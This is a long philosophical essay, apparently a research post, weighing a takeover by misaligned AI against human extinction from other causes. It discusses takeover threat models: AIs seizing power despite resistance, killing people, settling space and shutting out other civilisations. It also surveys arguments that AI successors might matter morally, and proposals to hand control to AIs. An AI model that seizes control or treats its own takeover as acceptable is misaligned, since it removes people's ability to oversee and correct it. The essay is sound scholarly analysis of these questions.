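Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the future a misaligned AI would create is worth at most a tiny fraction of the best one, it could still be substantially better than extinction in some sense that matters. Similarly, an investor who loses 99.9% of a billion dollars has lost nearly as much as one who loses all of it, but still has a million dollars.

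The reachable universe is large enough for this to matter. It contains about four billion galaxies that a civilisation could settle, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Suppose an AI filled all but one of them with worthless machinery and left the last to people. If that galaxy had a hundred billion stars with ten billion people around each, it would be home to 10²¹ people at a time, over a hundred billion times the Earth's present population. But they would have only one four-billionth of the galaxies, a share so small that a chart of the far future would show no visible difference between this takeover and an empty universe.

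Even a slight concern for what humans want, as one of the AI's many goals, might be enough to bring about something like this, since the AI would give up almost nothing. Rounding a small value to zero can also hide the fact that it is negative. If an AI leaves most of its space lifeless but fills a thousandth of it with suffering, that suffering covers four million galaxies. Nobody should call that roughly as good as nothing, even though its value share might be only −0.001.

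The equality also depends on the universe staying empty after extinction. Let q be the chance that someone else eventually uses the space humanity leaves, and s the value share of what they do with it. Ordinary extinction then has an expected value share of

q × s

and a takeover is equally bad only if its own share is about the same. With q at 0.5 and s at 0.2, extinction scores 0.1, while an AI that makes paperclips and keeps everyone out scores 0. Soares's estimates imply the same ranking wherever aliens would have arrived, and in the book's supplement he and Yudkowsky expect the AI to leave no room for other civilisations in its region of space.

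### Whether the difference changes what to do

Someone who thinks the two are about equally bad can accept all of this and still say that it hardly affects priorities. Suppose extinction loses everything and takeover loses 99%. Money that could cut the probability of either disaster by one percentage point would save 1% of the human future's value if spent on preventing extinction, and 0.99% if spent on preventing takeover. Nobody knows the probabilities, or the cost of reducing them, to within one part in a hundred. Even with the aliens of the last example, the losses are 90% and 100%, and an error of a few percentage points in either probability estimate could easily outweigh that difference.

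This view gives the right advice on dividing money between preventing pandemics and preventing takeover whenever both losses are nearly total. The gap between them matters more for work that would make a takeover less bad without making it less likely, which is one of the aims on MacAskill's list. Suppose a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and some research would raise its value share from 0.01 to 0.06, perhaps by making a misaligned AI more likely to leave people some galaxies. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. Reducing the chance of takeover by about half a percentage point would achieve as much. Whether the research is worth funding depends on its cost, but someone who had rounded the value of every takeover to zero would see no benefit in it.

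## The view that takeover is worse because it shuts others out

The two outcomes look equally bad only if a universe without humanity stays empty. If somebody else would eventually move in and do something worthwhile there, an AI that fills the galaxies first prevents it, and a pandemic does not. The argument has four premises:

1. If humanity died out and left no AI behind, others would eventually use much of the space that humanity would have used.
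2. Their use of it would have value.
3. A misaligned AI that took over would occupy that space and keep them out.
4. The AI's own use of the space would be worth less than theirs.

Takeover therefore destroys value that ordinary extinction leaves intact. This kind of loss is *displacement*, where one successor occupies space that another would have used better.

Let m be the value share of what the AI does. With q again as the chance that others use the space, and s as the value share of what they do there, takeover is worse than extinction whenever

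m < q × s

A paperclip maker has an m of 0, so any chance of worthwhile alien neighbours makes extinction the better outcome, though perhaps only slightly. This holds even if we are unsure that aliens exist or would be kind.

The argument makes extinction from other causes seem less bad, but it doesn't make takeover seem worse. A universe of paperclips is worth nothing whether or not anyone else wanted the space. Someone who accepts the four premises has no new reason to fear AI, but has reason to think that extinction from a pandemic would harm the far future less than it seemed.

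Displacement also happens only in galaxies that others would have reached after the AI did. Aliens may already hold some of the reachable galaxies by the time anything from Earth arrives, and others may be so isolated that nobody else would ever get there. In the isolated ones, an AI that does anything worthwhile is better than leaving them empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect horrifying results from the AI even by a standard that welcomes strange alien civilisations. The premise that an AI built by people would do worse than unknown aliens therefore does not rest on a preference for human tastes. Aliens could also lose control of their own AI, and this possibility lowers s because the space would then go to another paperclip maker.

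### How the argument developed

Most early versions of this argument appeared in online discussions. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which misaligned AIs, if any, would make good successors to humanity. One reader replied that if valuable alien life could probably exist in the part of the universe we can affect, an expansionist AI with no moral value would be much worse than humanity blowing itself up with nuclear weapons. That reply contains nearly the whole argument, but it leaves out that the aliens would have to spread into the space humanity left. Aliens who never leave their own planet would not use that space, though an AI could still do them terrible harm by taking their planet.

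In a worked example from a later discussion, there is one technological civilisation for every hundred galaxies, and each can reach its own hundred and its neighbours'. If an AI takes over the Earth, it turns our hundred galaxies into paperclips and lets nobody else use them. If an engineered virus kills everyone on Earth instead, a neighbouring civilisation can settle our galaxies. The person who proposed the example thought that aliens might share some of our values, since humans evolved to like fun and learning because both were useful, and the same could have happened elsewhere.

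One respondent assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it, and said they did not know what would happen otherwise. This assumption matters a lot because, if attackers usually win, a misaligned AI might keep its galaxies only until a stronger civilisation arrived. The aliens would lose some time and have to fight a war, but they would not lose the space for ever.

Another participant suggested that the argument might work even if aliens want nothing that we want. If civilisations elsewhere reason roughly as we do, our decision to leave room for other civilisations is evidence that they will do the same, and some of the room they leave will go to beings who share our values. But it is not obvious why we should leave room for aliens and not for the misaligned AI, which also has goals of its own.

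The assumptions in a further exchange were as favourable to the argument as possible: aliens are so common that hardly any resources go unused, and they create as much value as humanity would. One respondent concluded that takeover by an AI that goes on to settle space is then much worse than a disaster that only wipes humanity out. After such a disaster, aliens would arrive a little later than humanity would have. This delay would lose some value if every civilisation must end at the same fixed time, but far less than would be lost if the AI kept the aliens out altogether.

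Maxime Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, turned these assumptions into hypotheses to test. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not one of them comes from Earth. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that a civilisation from Earth would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others would. Both are stronger than the argument needs, since it requires only that others would use some of the space and do better with it than a misaligned AI would.

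Riché uses them to reconsider what people who care about the far future should aim for. Let S be the event that a spacefaring civilisation starts from Earth, including one run by misaligned AI, and let A be the event that this civilisation has good values. Then

P(A and S) = P(S) × P(A | S)

Riché says that most AI safety work tries to raise the left-hand side. Preventing a deadly pandemic raises it by increasing P(S). But if others would use the space equally well, it hardly matters whether the civilisation that settles it comes from Earth. It still matters a great deal whether a civilisation that does leave Earth is good, so P(A | S) is the better target.

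### Greenblatt's ranking

Some people who accept the displacement argument still see value in a future controlled by AI. In 2024 the alignment researcher Eric Neyman asked colleagues whether the value of a world under misaligned AI rounds to zero. Greenblatt replied that control by misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because there might be aliens, but considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of the resources of other galaxies.

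The two statements are compatible because, without a civilisation from Earth, aliens might come or nobody might. AI control can therefore be worse than having no civilisation from Earth and still better than an empty universe. The value shares below are invented to fit Greenblatt's ordering.

| Outcome | Who uses the distant galaxies | Value share |
|---|---|---|
| People stay in control | People, or successors they choose | 1 |
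| No spacefaring civilisation from Earth | Aliens, with a chance of 0.5 and a value share of 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Misaligned AI takes control | The AI | 0.07 |
| Nobody ever uses the resources | Nobody | 0 |

In the same way, a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £20 is worth more than £7, even though £7 is much better than a losing ticket.

Greenblatt's ranking of takeover against extinction therefore depends on the chance that aliens would use the space. In the example, AI control becomes the better outcome if that chance falls below 0.07 ÷ 0.2, or 35%. Someone with Greenblatt's views who became certain that we are alone would have to conclude that takeover is considerably better than a pandemic that kills everyone. The reader who called an expansionist AI "much worse" than nuclear war assumed the AI had no value at all, so without aliens that reader would have to consider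 the two disasters equally bad.

Greenblatt thought perhaps half the value of control by an AI would come from the AI's own existence and activities. The other half would come from "acausal trade", in which civilisations that can never communicate still do things for each other, because each can predict that the other would reciprocate. Another participant's best guess was that the total value would be negative, partly because of the suffering an AI might cause. If so, takeover is worse than extinction even if there are no aliens for the AI to displace.

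People who spread through space would shut others out too. With the numbers in the table, human control is worth 0.9 more than extinction, not 1, because aliens would otherwise have achieved 0.1 on average. If we expected others to do better than people would, the same reasoning would count against human expansion. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares rejects destroying ourselves and hoping for aliens. He finds it plausible, though hard to predict, that a random alien species would do drastically worse than even unassisted humans.

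### What if the AI never leaves Earth?

Some AI catastrophes might produce nothing that spreads. One participant in the discussion of the hundred galaxies doubted that a disaster would necessarily follow the familiar story, in which a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then expands because resources help with almost any goal. They agreed that such an agent would probably seek resources, but thought nobody should be more than 90% confident about any feature of the world after a disaster caused by technology that does not yet exist.

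*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, a later post in Riché's series, gives three reasons why a misaligned AI might destroy humanity without going on to settle space. Destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving, so an AI may become capable of the first before it can reliably do both. Developers may also train AIs not to value their own survival or long-term influence, although this training may not have fully worked on a misaligned AI. And AIs might fight one another within milliseconds, too fast to think well. In its calculations, the post assumes a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would settle space.

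If the AI breaks down or stays at home, other civilisations can use the galaxies just as they could after a pandemic. Let e be the chance that a misaligned AI expands, and suppose that whatever it does on Earth alone is negligible on this scale. Takeover then has an expected value share of

e × m + (1 − e) × q × s

and extinction is better than takeover by

e × (q × s − m)

With the numbers in the table, the gap is 0.03 if the AI is certain to expand and 0.015 if the chance of expansion is 50%. Uncertainty about expansion therefore narrows the gap but cannot make takeover the better outcome, which would require a change in q, s or m.

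The formula also shows why someone might want to keep a misaligned AI on Earth. Riché calls this "Plan B AI Safety". Developers could train early systems to actively prefer not to settle space, and remove the preference later if the systems turned out to accept correction. If training failed in other respects but this preference survived, the AI might take over the Earth and leave the rest of the universe alone.

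Greenblatt's two comparisons support Plan B if aliens are likely enough and oppose it otherwise. If others would make better use of the galaxies, Plan B leaves the galaxies to them. But if nobody else would ever come and the AI's civilisation would have been worth 0.07, keeping it at home loses all of that value.

### A new species on Earth

The others who use the space could also come from Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that some animals would probably survive human extinction. In the hundreds of millions of years that remain, their descendants might build a technological civilisation and eventually settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz would still prefer humanity's descendants to do it, because our considered values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain.

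A misaligned AI could shut out this successor even if it never left Earth, by covering the planet with factories or preventing any rival from developing. Such an AI could therefore be worse for others than a pandemic that caused human extinction.

Counting both kinds of successor raises the chance that somebody uses the space. If a is the chance that a new species on Earth does so, b is the chance that aliens do, and the two are independent, then

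q = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In a 2023 comment that Riché quotes, MacAskill said one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technologically capable species evolving and 90% on aliens settling the star systems we would have settled. If the new species were certain to settle space, q would be 99%. Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe. But even if b, the chance that aliens settle those systems, is only 40%, q is still 94%, so someone who doubts that there are aliens can accept the displacement argument. The argument is weakest in assuming that a new species would settle space, since it could destroy itself first, as humanity did.

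Christiano (2018) roughly estimated that spending about $10 million on carefully chosen messages to a later civilisation could make extinction from causes other than AI about 1/300 less bad. The messages would be hard to place, because anything on the Earth's surface soon ends up far underground. Their readers would also share no language with us. Christiano said in an interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) that he would want to include a warning about AI alignment. After an AI takeover, there might never be another species on Earth to read the messages.

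## The view that takeover is less bad because AI successors may matter

Displacement makes takeover worse than ordinary extinction only if m, the value share of what the AI does, is small. Some philosophers and AI researchers think m could be large. Unlike an empty universe, an AI civilisation might be full of minds with good lives, or might achieve worthwhile things.

### Which AIs would be good successors?

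Paul Christiano's 2018 discussion of successors separates two properties that people easily confuse. An AI may be a *moral patient*, meaning that people can wrong it, for example by making it suffer. Or it may have goals that we should be glad to see fulfilled. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* takes up this distinction and compares AI with animals. Many people think animals deserve consideration because they can suffer, but nobody would put them in charge of the galaxy. Christiano thought that, for the far future, an AI's goals matter more than whether it is a moral patient, because those goals would determine what happens across the rest of the universe.

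Christiano called an AI a good successor if giving it the world is better than taking a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction has a value share of 0 and aligned AI has a value share of 1, a good successor needs more than 0.9. That is a much higher standard than being better than extinction. An AI with a value share of 0.3 would fall far short of it, but its takeover would lose less value than a pandemic that left the universe empty. Christiano also agreed, in passing, with a reader who preferred a universe of paperclips to extinction.

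Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspected that these people think of AI as a child, and that thinking of it as a corporation would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. Companies will also be able to build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy. If an AI with PepsiCo's goals seemed more human than humans do, objecting to giving it the universe would seem monstrous.

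Christiano also rejected the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor, using a thought experiment. Suppose people simulate the Earth on a computer and let evolution run, restarting it as often as necessary, until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appears. They then show its members the real world and hand over control. These beings come from the same kind of process as we do, though nobody designed them to want what humans want, and Christiano doubted that their worth would depend on details such as whether their planet is 10% smaller than ours.

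If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thought this would be better for everyone than accepting a 10% risk of extinction. But a civilisation could cheat by keeping its own planet and gaining a second. The people running a simulation would therefore test whether its inhabitants would make the same sacrifice in their place, and release them only if they would. If one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times as many resources. We also have a selfish reason to take part, since we might be in such a simulation ourselves, being tested for our generosity.

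Christiano admitted that this is a hopeless way to build AI. The thought experiment matters because if one kind of unaligned AI would be a good successor, many other kinds probably would be too, and somebody needs to find out which ones. If he had to guess, Christiano said, valuable unaligned AIs could recover 25% of the expected value we would lose by failing at alignment. He said more thought might move the figure down to 0% or above 90%.

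He still preferred aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that is probably good. People with aligned AI can think for as long as they like and hand over to other minds later, whereas handing over now can't be undone. This is a good reason to prevent takeover, but it doesn't help rank takeover against a pandemic, because a pandemic that kills everyone also leaves nobody to do the thinking.

### Would people do any better?

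Christiano imagined people who go on to reflect carefully about what is good. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compared unaligned AI with people as they are. His main argument assumes total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the largest sum of welfare. (He reached different conclusions for people who care chiefly about the human species or about those alive today.)

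A utilitarian has no reason to favour human preferences over an AI's. Alignment changes whose preferences are satisfied, but someone's are satisfied either way. Barnett concluded that alignment work has no clear value for a utilitarian unless it leads to more conscious beings, or happier ones.

An AI with strange goals could still have experiences. Barnett imagined a civilisation of conscious beings who enjoy making paperclips. Wanting a paperclip is no sillier in itself than wanting a luxury watch, and a utilitarian counts the satisfaction of both. He also doubted that consciousness is rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with us was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If experience arose separately in such different brains, it might arise again in machines. Several theories of consciousness make this more plausible, because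 they tie consciousness to how a mind handles information rather than to what it is made of. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to information that a mind broadcasts to many of its parts at once, and engineers could build an AI that does this.

Octopuses are weaker evidence for AI consciousness than they seem. If Soares is right that a process can steer the world powerfully without having experiences, consciousness could evolve many times in animals without being part of what makes an AI powerful.

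Barnett added that AIs might matter morally even if they aren't conscious. According to *preference utilitarianism*, the value of an outcome depends on whether beings get what they want, and an AI might have preferences without feeling anything.

He then questioned how good a human future would be. Few people are utilitarians. People are having fewer children, and no country has adopted the drastic policies that a strict utilitarian might recommend to raise its birth rate. Humans create other conscious creatures mostly to use them, for example as meat. They like to leave wilderness alone, although a utilitarian might prefer to cover it with data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expected people with obedient AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the machines that served them were conscious would depend on which machines were cheapest, as it would in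 an economy that served AIs.

If all this is right, an AI successor could have a value share of around 1, or more. By utilitarian standards, takeover would then do little harm beyond the harm to people alive at the time, while extinction from a pandemic could destroy nearly all of the future's value.

### Good done on purpose and good done by accident

Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where value would come from. He expected nearly all of it to come from deliberate efforts to create it, whether humans or AIs were in control. A given computer could produce far more welfare by running minds designed to have wonderful lives than by running digital workers who happen to enjoy their jobs.

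A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose that whoever controls the resources devotes a fraction f of them to creating as much welfare as possible. The rest go to other purposes, and produce d times as much welfare per unit by accident. Total welfare is then proportional to

f + (1 − f) × d

Suppose f is 0.1 for humans and 0 for an AI. If accidental welfare is negligible, with d at 0.001, humans score 0.101 and the AI scores 0.001, so the AI's value share is about 0.01. If d is 0.5, the scores are 0.55 and 0.5, and the AI's value share is about 0.91. Barnett's argument therefore works only if d is large or AIs are about as altruistic as people.

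Greenblatt thought humans would eventually devote a good deal of their resources to altruism. They would have a very long time to reflect, with much cleverer advisers, and the richest people already devote large parts of their wealth to what they call altruism. Even if 90% of people cared only about status, they might spend their money on land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, so the other 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply and use it to do good.

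Barnett answered that a selfish AI that makes itself intensely happy adds as much welfare as one that makes somebody else just as happy. Greenblatt doubted that selfish beings would create enough minds for this to matter. He also suspected that current training methods give AIs preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences, in which case they would have no particular wish to make themselves happy.

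Barnett also asked why AIs should be less altruistic than people, given that they learn from human writing. Greenblatt replied, in part, that the relevant preferences are those of AIs that have seized power, probably despite human resistance, rather than those of typical AIs. An AI that had modest ambitions or respected people's wishes would be less likely to seize power. This selection is a good reason to expect ruthlessness towards people. It is weaker evidence about what the AI would do with distant galaxies, since a fanatical utilitarian might seize power in order to fill them with joy.

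*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicts that unaligned AIs will join society and campaign for legal rights rather than overthrow governments by force. AIs that gained influence this way would not be selected for ruthlessness. But if people knowingly gave them that power, it would not be a takeover.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the case for human control in a toy model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, all built from humanity's general moral concepts, one of which is Shah's own. Humanity holds a thousand of them. Shah's are certainly included, so an AI aligned with humanity gives them a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random selection of S sets. The chance that Shah's are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is

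S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

By Shah's standards, human control is a thousand times better. The same calculation applies to utilitarianism or any other values that some humans are known to hold.

Barnett objected that utilitarianism may not be a rare accident, because creating lots of good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of mind might arrive at. He also pointed out that future humans will have different values from ours, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah found this change in human values somewhat worrying too, but expected to have more in common with future people than with AIs.

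The factor of a thousand also depends on treating all values except Shah's own as worthless. If a future run on any other set of values were worth a tenth as much to him as one run on his own, human control would score about 0.101 and AI control about 0.100.

None of these replies implies that an AI future is equal in value to an empty universe, and neither does Greenblatt's ranking. The replies are reasons to think that m is a small fraction.

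### Humanity's heirs

The news site Vox describes "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026) quotes this definition in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* and objects that it leaves out a larger group, the many people in Silicon Valley who want "posthumans" to replace our species but want them to be transformed versions of people, such as minds moved into computers. Such a replacement would not be human extinction as defined earlier.

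In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to outgrow and replace biological humans, and saw them as the children of our minds. Parents don't usually think it a catastrophe when their children outlive and surpass them. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such descendants could also make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours end.

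*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) gives a more formal argument. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds with every quality that matters morally, including joy, love and creativity. He also assumes that we could leave out human faults. We age, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured survival over happiness.

Shiller then argues that people should make life much better for those who come after them whenever the sacrifice is fairly small, even if this changes who those successors are. Most people think it is wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even though the people who suffer would never have existed if we had acted differently. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this duty not to harm the future while denying that we have reason to benefit it.

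Land, energy and materials are limited, and Shiller argues that artificial minds could use them to live much better lives than ours. He concludes that once we can make such minds, we should bring about our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that some imperfection makes life deeper, and he replies that designers could give artificial minds the ideal amount of it. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks this would probably be harder, and human bodies would still need food and farmland. The third is that diversity is valuable, and he replies that artificial minds could be more varied than people, with a few human communities kept for variety's sake. He accepts that someone could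 reasonably doubt whether artificial minds are possible, or whether we could ever know that we had made one.

Shiller's argument gives little support to takeover. The successors he describes live well because careful designers made sure of it, whereas a misaligned AI results from a design failure. He also requires that the harm to living people be small, and a takeover that killed them would not meet that condition. But anyone who accepts his reasoning has to accept that a future without humans could have a value share above 1.

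Richard Sutton thinks that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will succeed us whether or not we want them to. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons. Humanity has no shared view of how to run the world and no organisation that could impose one. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They will not stop at human-level intelligence. And over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life, and says that we can choose whether to regard them as our offspring and be proud of them.

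The four reasons are about what will happen, not whether it will be good, and Sutton allows that some possible outcomes are bad. Patel accepted all four but replied that kinship is not enough to reassure us, because the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, whereas a takeover is by definition imposed on people.

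According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. A human future might depend on the labour of enormous numbers of AIs. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if we create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be very hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. If people kept control by mistreating trillions of conscious AIs, the human future would be worth less, and a future with AI successors could more easily be as good.

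### Handing over on purpose

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), writing as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because designers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. The AIs in this proposal would reason about ethics and change their minds instead of preserving 21st-century values.

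The proposal has strict conditions. Before handing over control, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. The AIs should be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be far more intelligent than people. They should also have made good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

A takeover by misaligned AI has none of these safeguards. Bentham's Bulldog worries about "amoral profit-maximizing AIs" gaining most of the world's resources, and wants a handover partly to avoid serious moral mistakes. AIs that had passed these tests would not be misaligned, and a willing handover to them would not be a takeover.

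The case for a handover still affects how takeover ranks against extinction, because it assumes that a future under human control would achieve little of what is possible. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of a future guided by the correct view, and that the unguided future expected without a handover would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. That is under 1% of the value of the best future. If so, a misaligned AI that achieved just 0.5% of the best future's value would have a value share of more than 0.5, meaning more than half the value of the future expected without a handover.

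Critics think such views are common among people who build AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but thought that would be much better than everyone dying. Choosing between extinction and a benevolent AI is easier than choosing between extinction and a misaligned one. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

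### Does anyone have to feel anything?

An AI future is better than an empty one only if it contains something good. Many people who would welcome AI successors think that depends on conscious experience. The podcast host Daniel Faggella titled his interview with the astronomer Martin Rees about humanity's successors *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

The experience also has to be good on balance. In the discussion of Christiano's question, one participant noted that pain is common among animals because it helps guide their behaviour. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain, if that was the most efficient way to make them work. A commenter on Barnett's essay had a similar worry about fear and stress, and expected AIs to spend much more time producing than consuming. A future with conscious AIs could therefore be worse than an empty universe as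 well as better.

Others doubt that experience is necessary. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, Shulman points out that people care about more than their own feelings. They want their children to do well, for example, and want to be remembered after they die. He thinks it looks arbitrary to count only preferences about one's own experiences. Someone could go further and say that an AI benefits when its plans succeed, even if it feels nothing. Peter Singer, by contrast, argues that only beings that can feel have morally relevant interests.

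The two views give different verdicts on some AI futures.

| What fills the universe | If only experience counts | If preferences count even without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Minds that enjoy their lives and get what they want | Better than empty | Better than empty |
| Unfeeling AIs that get what they want | No better than empty | Better than empty |
| Machines that neither feel nor want anything | No better than empty | No better than empty, unless they satisfy an AI's preferences |
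| Workers that suffer and want to stop | Worse than empty | Worse than empty, unless other satisfied preferences outweigh theirs |

If preferences count morally even when they aren't felt, it matters how many beings have them. A single AI that gets what it wants across a billion galaxies might count for no more than one very satisfied person, while a billion billion separate AIs might count for more than everyone who has ever lived.

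A million years after a takeover, the galaxy could look like a great civilisation even though nothing in it has any experience. Machines could mine the planets, repair one another, prove theorems that no human could follow, send messages between the stars and build telescopes to watch for rivals, without ever being pleased by a proof or feeling lonely. If only experience counts, this galaxy is worth no more than Soares's puppet shows, and the outcome is no better than extinction.

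Let p be the chance that the AI's future contains enough good experience to be better than an empty universe, and let v be its value share if it does. If it is otherwise worth nothing, then

m = p × v

Suppose v is 0.3, and others would achieve 0.1 on average after ordinary extinction. Takeover is then less bad than extinction if p is above one in three. With Soares's chance of about 10%, m is 0.03, so takeover is worse. Someone who thinks, as Barnett does, that consciousness comes naturally to sophisticated minds might put p at 80%. In that case m is 0.24, and takeover is less bad.

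Even if today's AIs were proven conscious, p would still be uncertain, because an AI that had taken over could later replace conscious minds with unconscious machines that need fewer resources.

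## Views that do not judge by the total value of the far future

Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today can rank a takeover against a pandemic without knowing whether an AI's workers in other galaxies would be conscious. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett separates three moral perspectives by what matters most on each:

- *Total utilitarianism combined with longtermism*: eventually filling the cosmos with "numerous happy beings".
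- *Human species preservationism*: making sure that the human species continues to exist, whatever an impartial utilitarian would recommend.
- *Near-termism, or present-person-affecting views*: improving the lives of people who exist now or will exist in the near future.

The arguments about value shares mostly belong to the first perspective. Barnett finds the first and third perspectives most compelling and rejects the second. He grants that there are other moral views. Two that bear on takeover are a view based on people's freedom to govern themselves and a view on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness.

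### People who exist now or will exist anyway

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which people die, from "Being Extinct", the condition that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, everything bad about extinction lies in the process. Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone within a week, by means nobody understands, and then uses the atoms in their bodies for its own goals. Someone with an equivalence view would compare this with a pandemic by how much pain and fear each caused and how many years of life people lost. What the AI does with the atoms wouldn't matter, and neither would any aliens it keeps out. If both disasters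 killed all eight billion people, they would be nearly equally bad, and the one that killed more gently would be slightly less bad.

Survivors make a much larger difference. Suppose the average person has 40 good years left. Let f be the fraction of people the AI kills, and let u be the quality of the survivors' lives, where 1 is as good as before and 0 is no better than being dead. If survivors live as long as they would have anyway, the average loss in good years is

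40 × [1 − (1 − f) × u]

Extinction loses all 40 years. A takeover that kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors with a u of 0.8 loses 24 years. But if the survivors' lives are as bad as ordinary lives are good, so that u is −1, the loss is 60 years, and extinction would have been better. An AI that could stop ageing might also prolong their misery for centuries.

Lives worse than death are possible. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom judged that being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. People often mispredict how they would feel in such a state, but some patients who are in one choose euthanasia. However, a misaligned AI would need a reason to keep people miserable, and indifference isn't one. So on this view takeover is probably less bad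 than extinction, by an amount that depends on how many people survive it.

Adding up years of life in this way can have unpleasant results. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die anyway unless someone finds a cure for ageing. If survivors could expect 1,400 years of life, even a 3% chance of surviving would give each person an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certainty that 97% of people die. One critic pointed out that most people would be appalled by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

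A deeper problem is how to be neutral about new lives. Suppose a world without Ann is exactly as good as the same world with a contented Ann, and also exactly as good as one with a delighted Ann. The two worlds with Ann must then be equally good, but the second is plainly better for her. A defender can answer that worlds with and without Ann cannot be ranked, rather than being equally good. The philosopher John Broome objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. If an AI kills a billion people and creates a trillion happy minds, the deaths are bad and the new minds are supposed to make the outcome neither better nor worse, so the outcome should be worse than peace. Yet on this view, the two may be impossible to rank.

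In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek object to arguments that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing. If they can be, the enormous number of possible future people matters again, and so do the questions about who uses the galaxies.

### Humanity for its own sake

Barnett's preservationist has a different reason to care about extinction. Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives with the idea that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains that Frick compares humanity to great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature, and thinks that anyone who responds properly to its value will be disposed to keep it going. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* groups Frick with G. A. Cohen, who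 emphasised conserving valuable things that already exist. If someone burns down a medieval cathedral and builds a finer one on the site, people who loved the old cathedral have still lost it.

On views that value humanity itself, an AI civilisation would not make up for human extinction, however splendid it was. An AI takeover that kills everyone is therefore about as bad as a pandemic that kills everyone. A new intelligent species on Earth would not make up for the loss either.

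Other people value humanity for what it does. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their full lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He thought that many of their activities would come to seem pointless, including cancer research, because so much of what we do relies on other people carrying on after us. If an AI killed everyone and continued the research, the cancer research would still seem pointless, since nobody would be left to get cancer. Torres describes an "unfinished business argument", on which extinction is bad partly because it would stop projects that span generations, such as the search for a complete theory of the universe. A physicist might be less troubled by the AI than by the asteroid, because the AI could finish that search.

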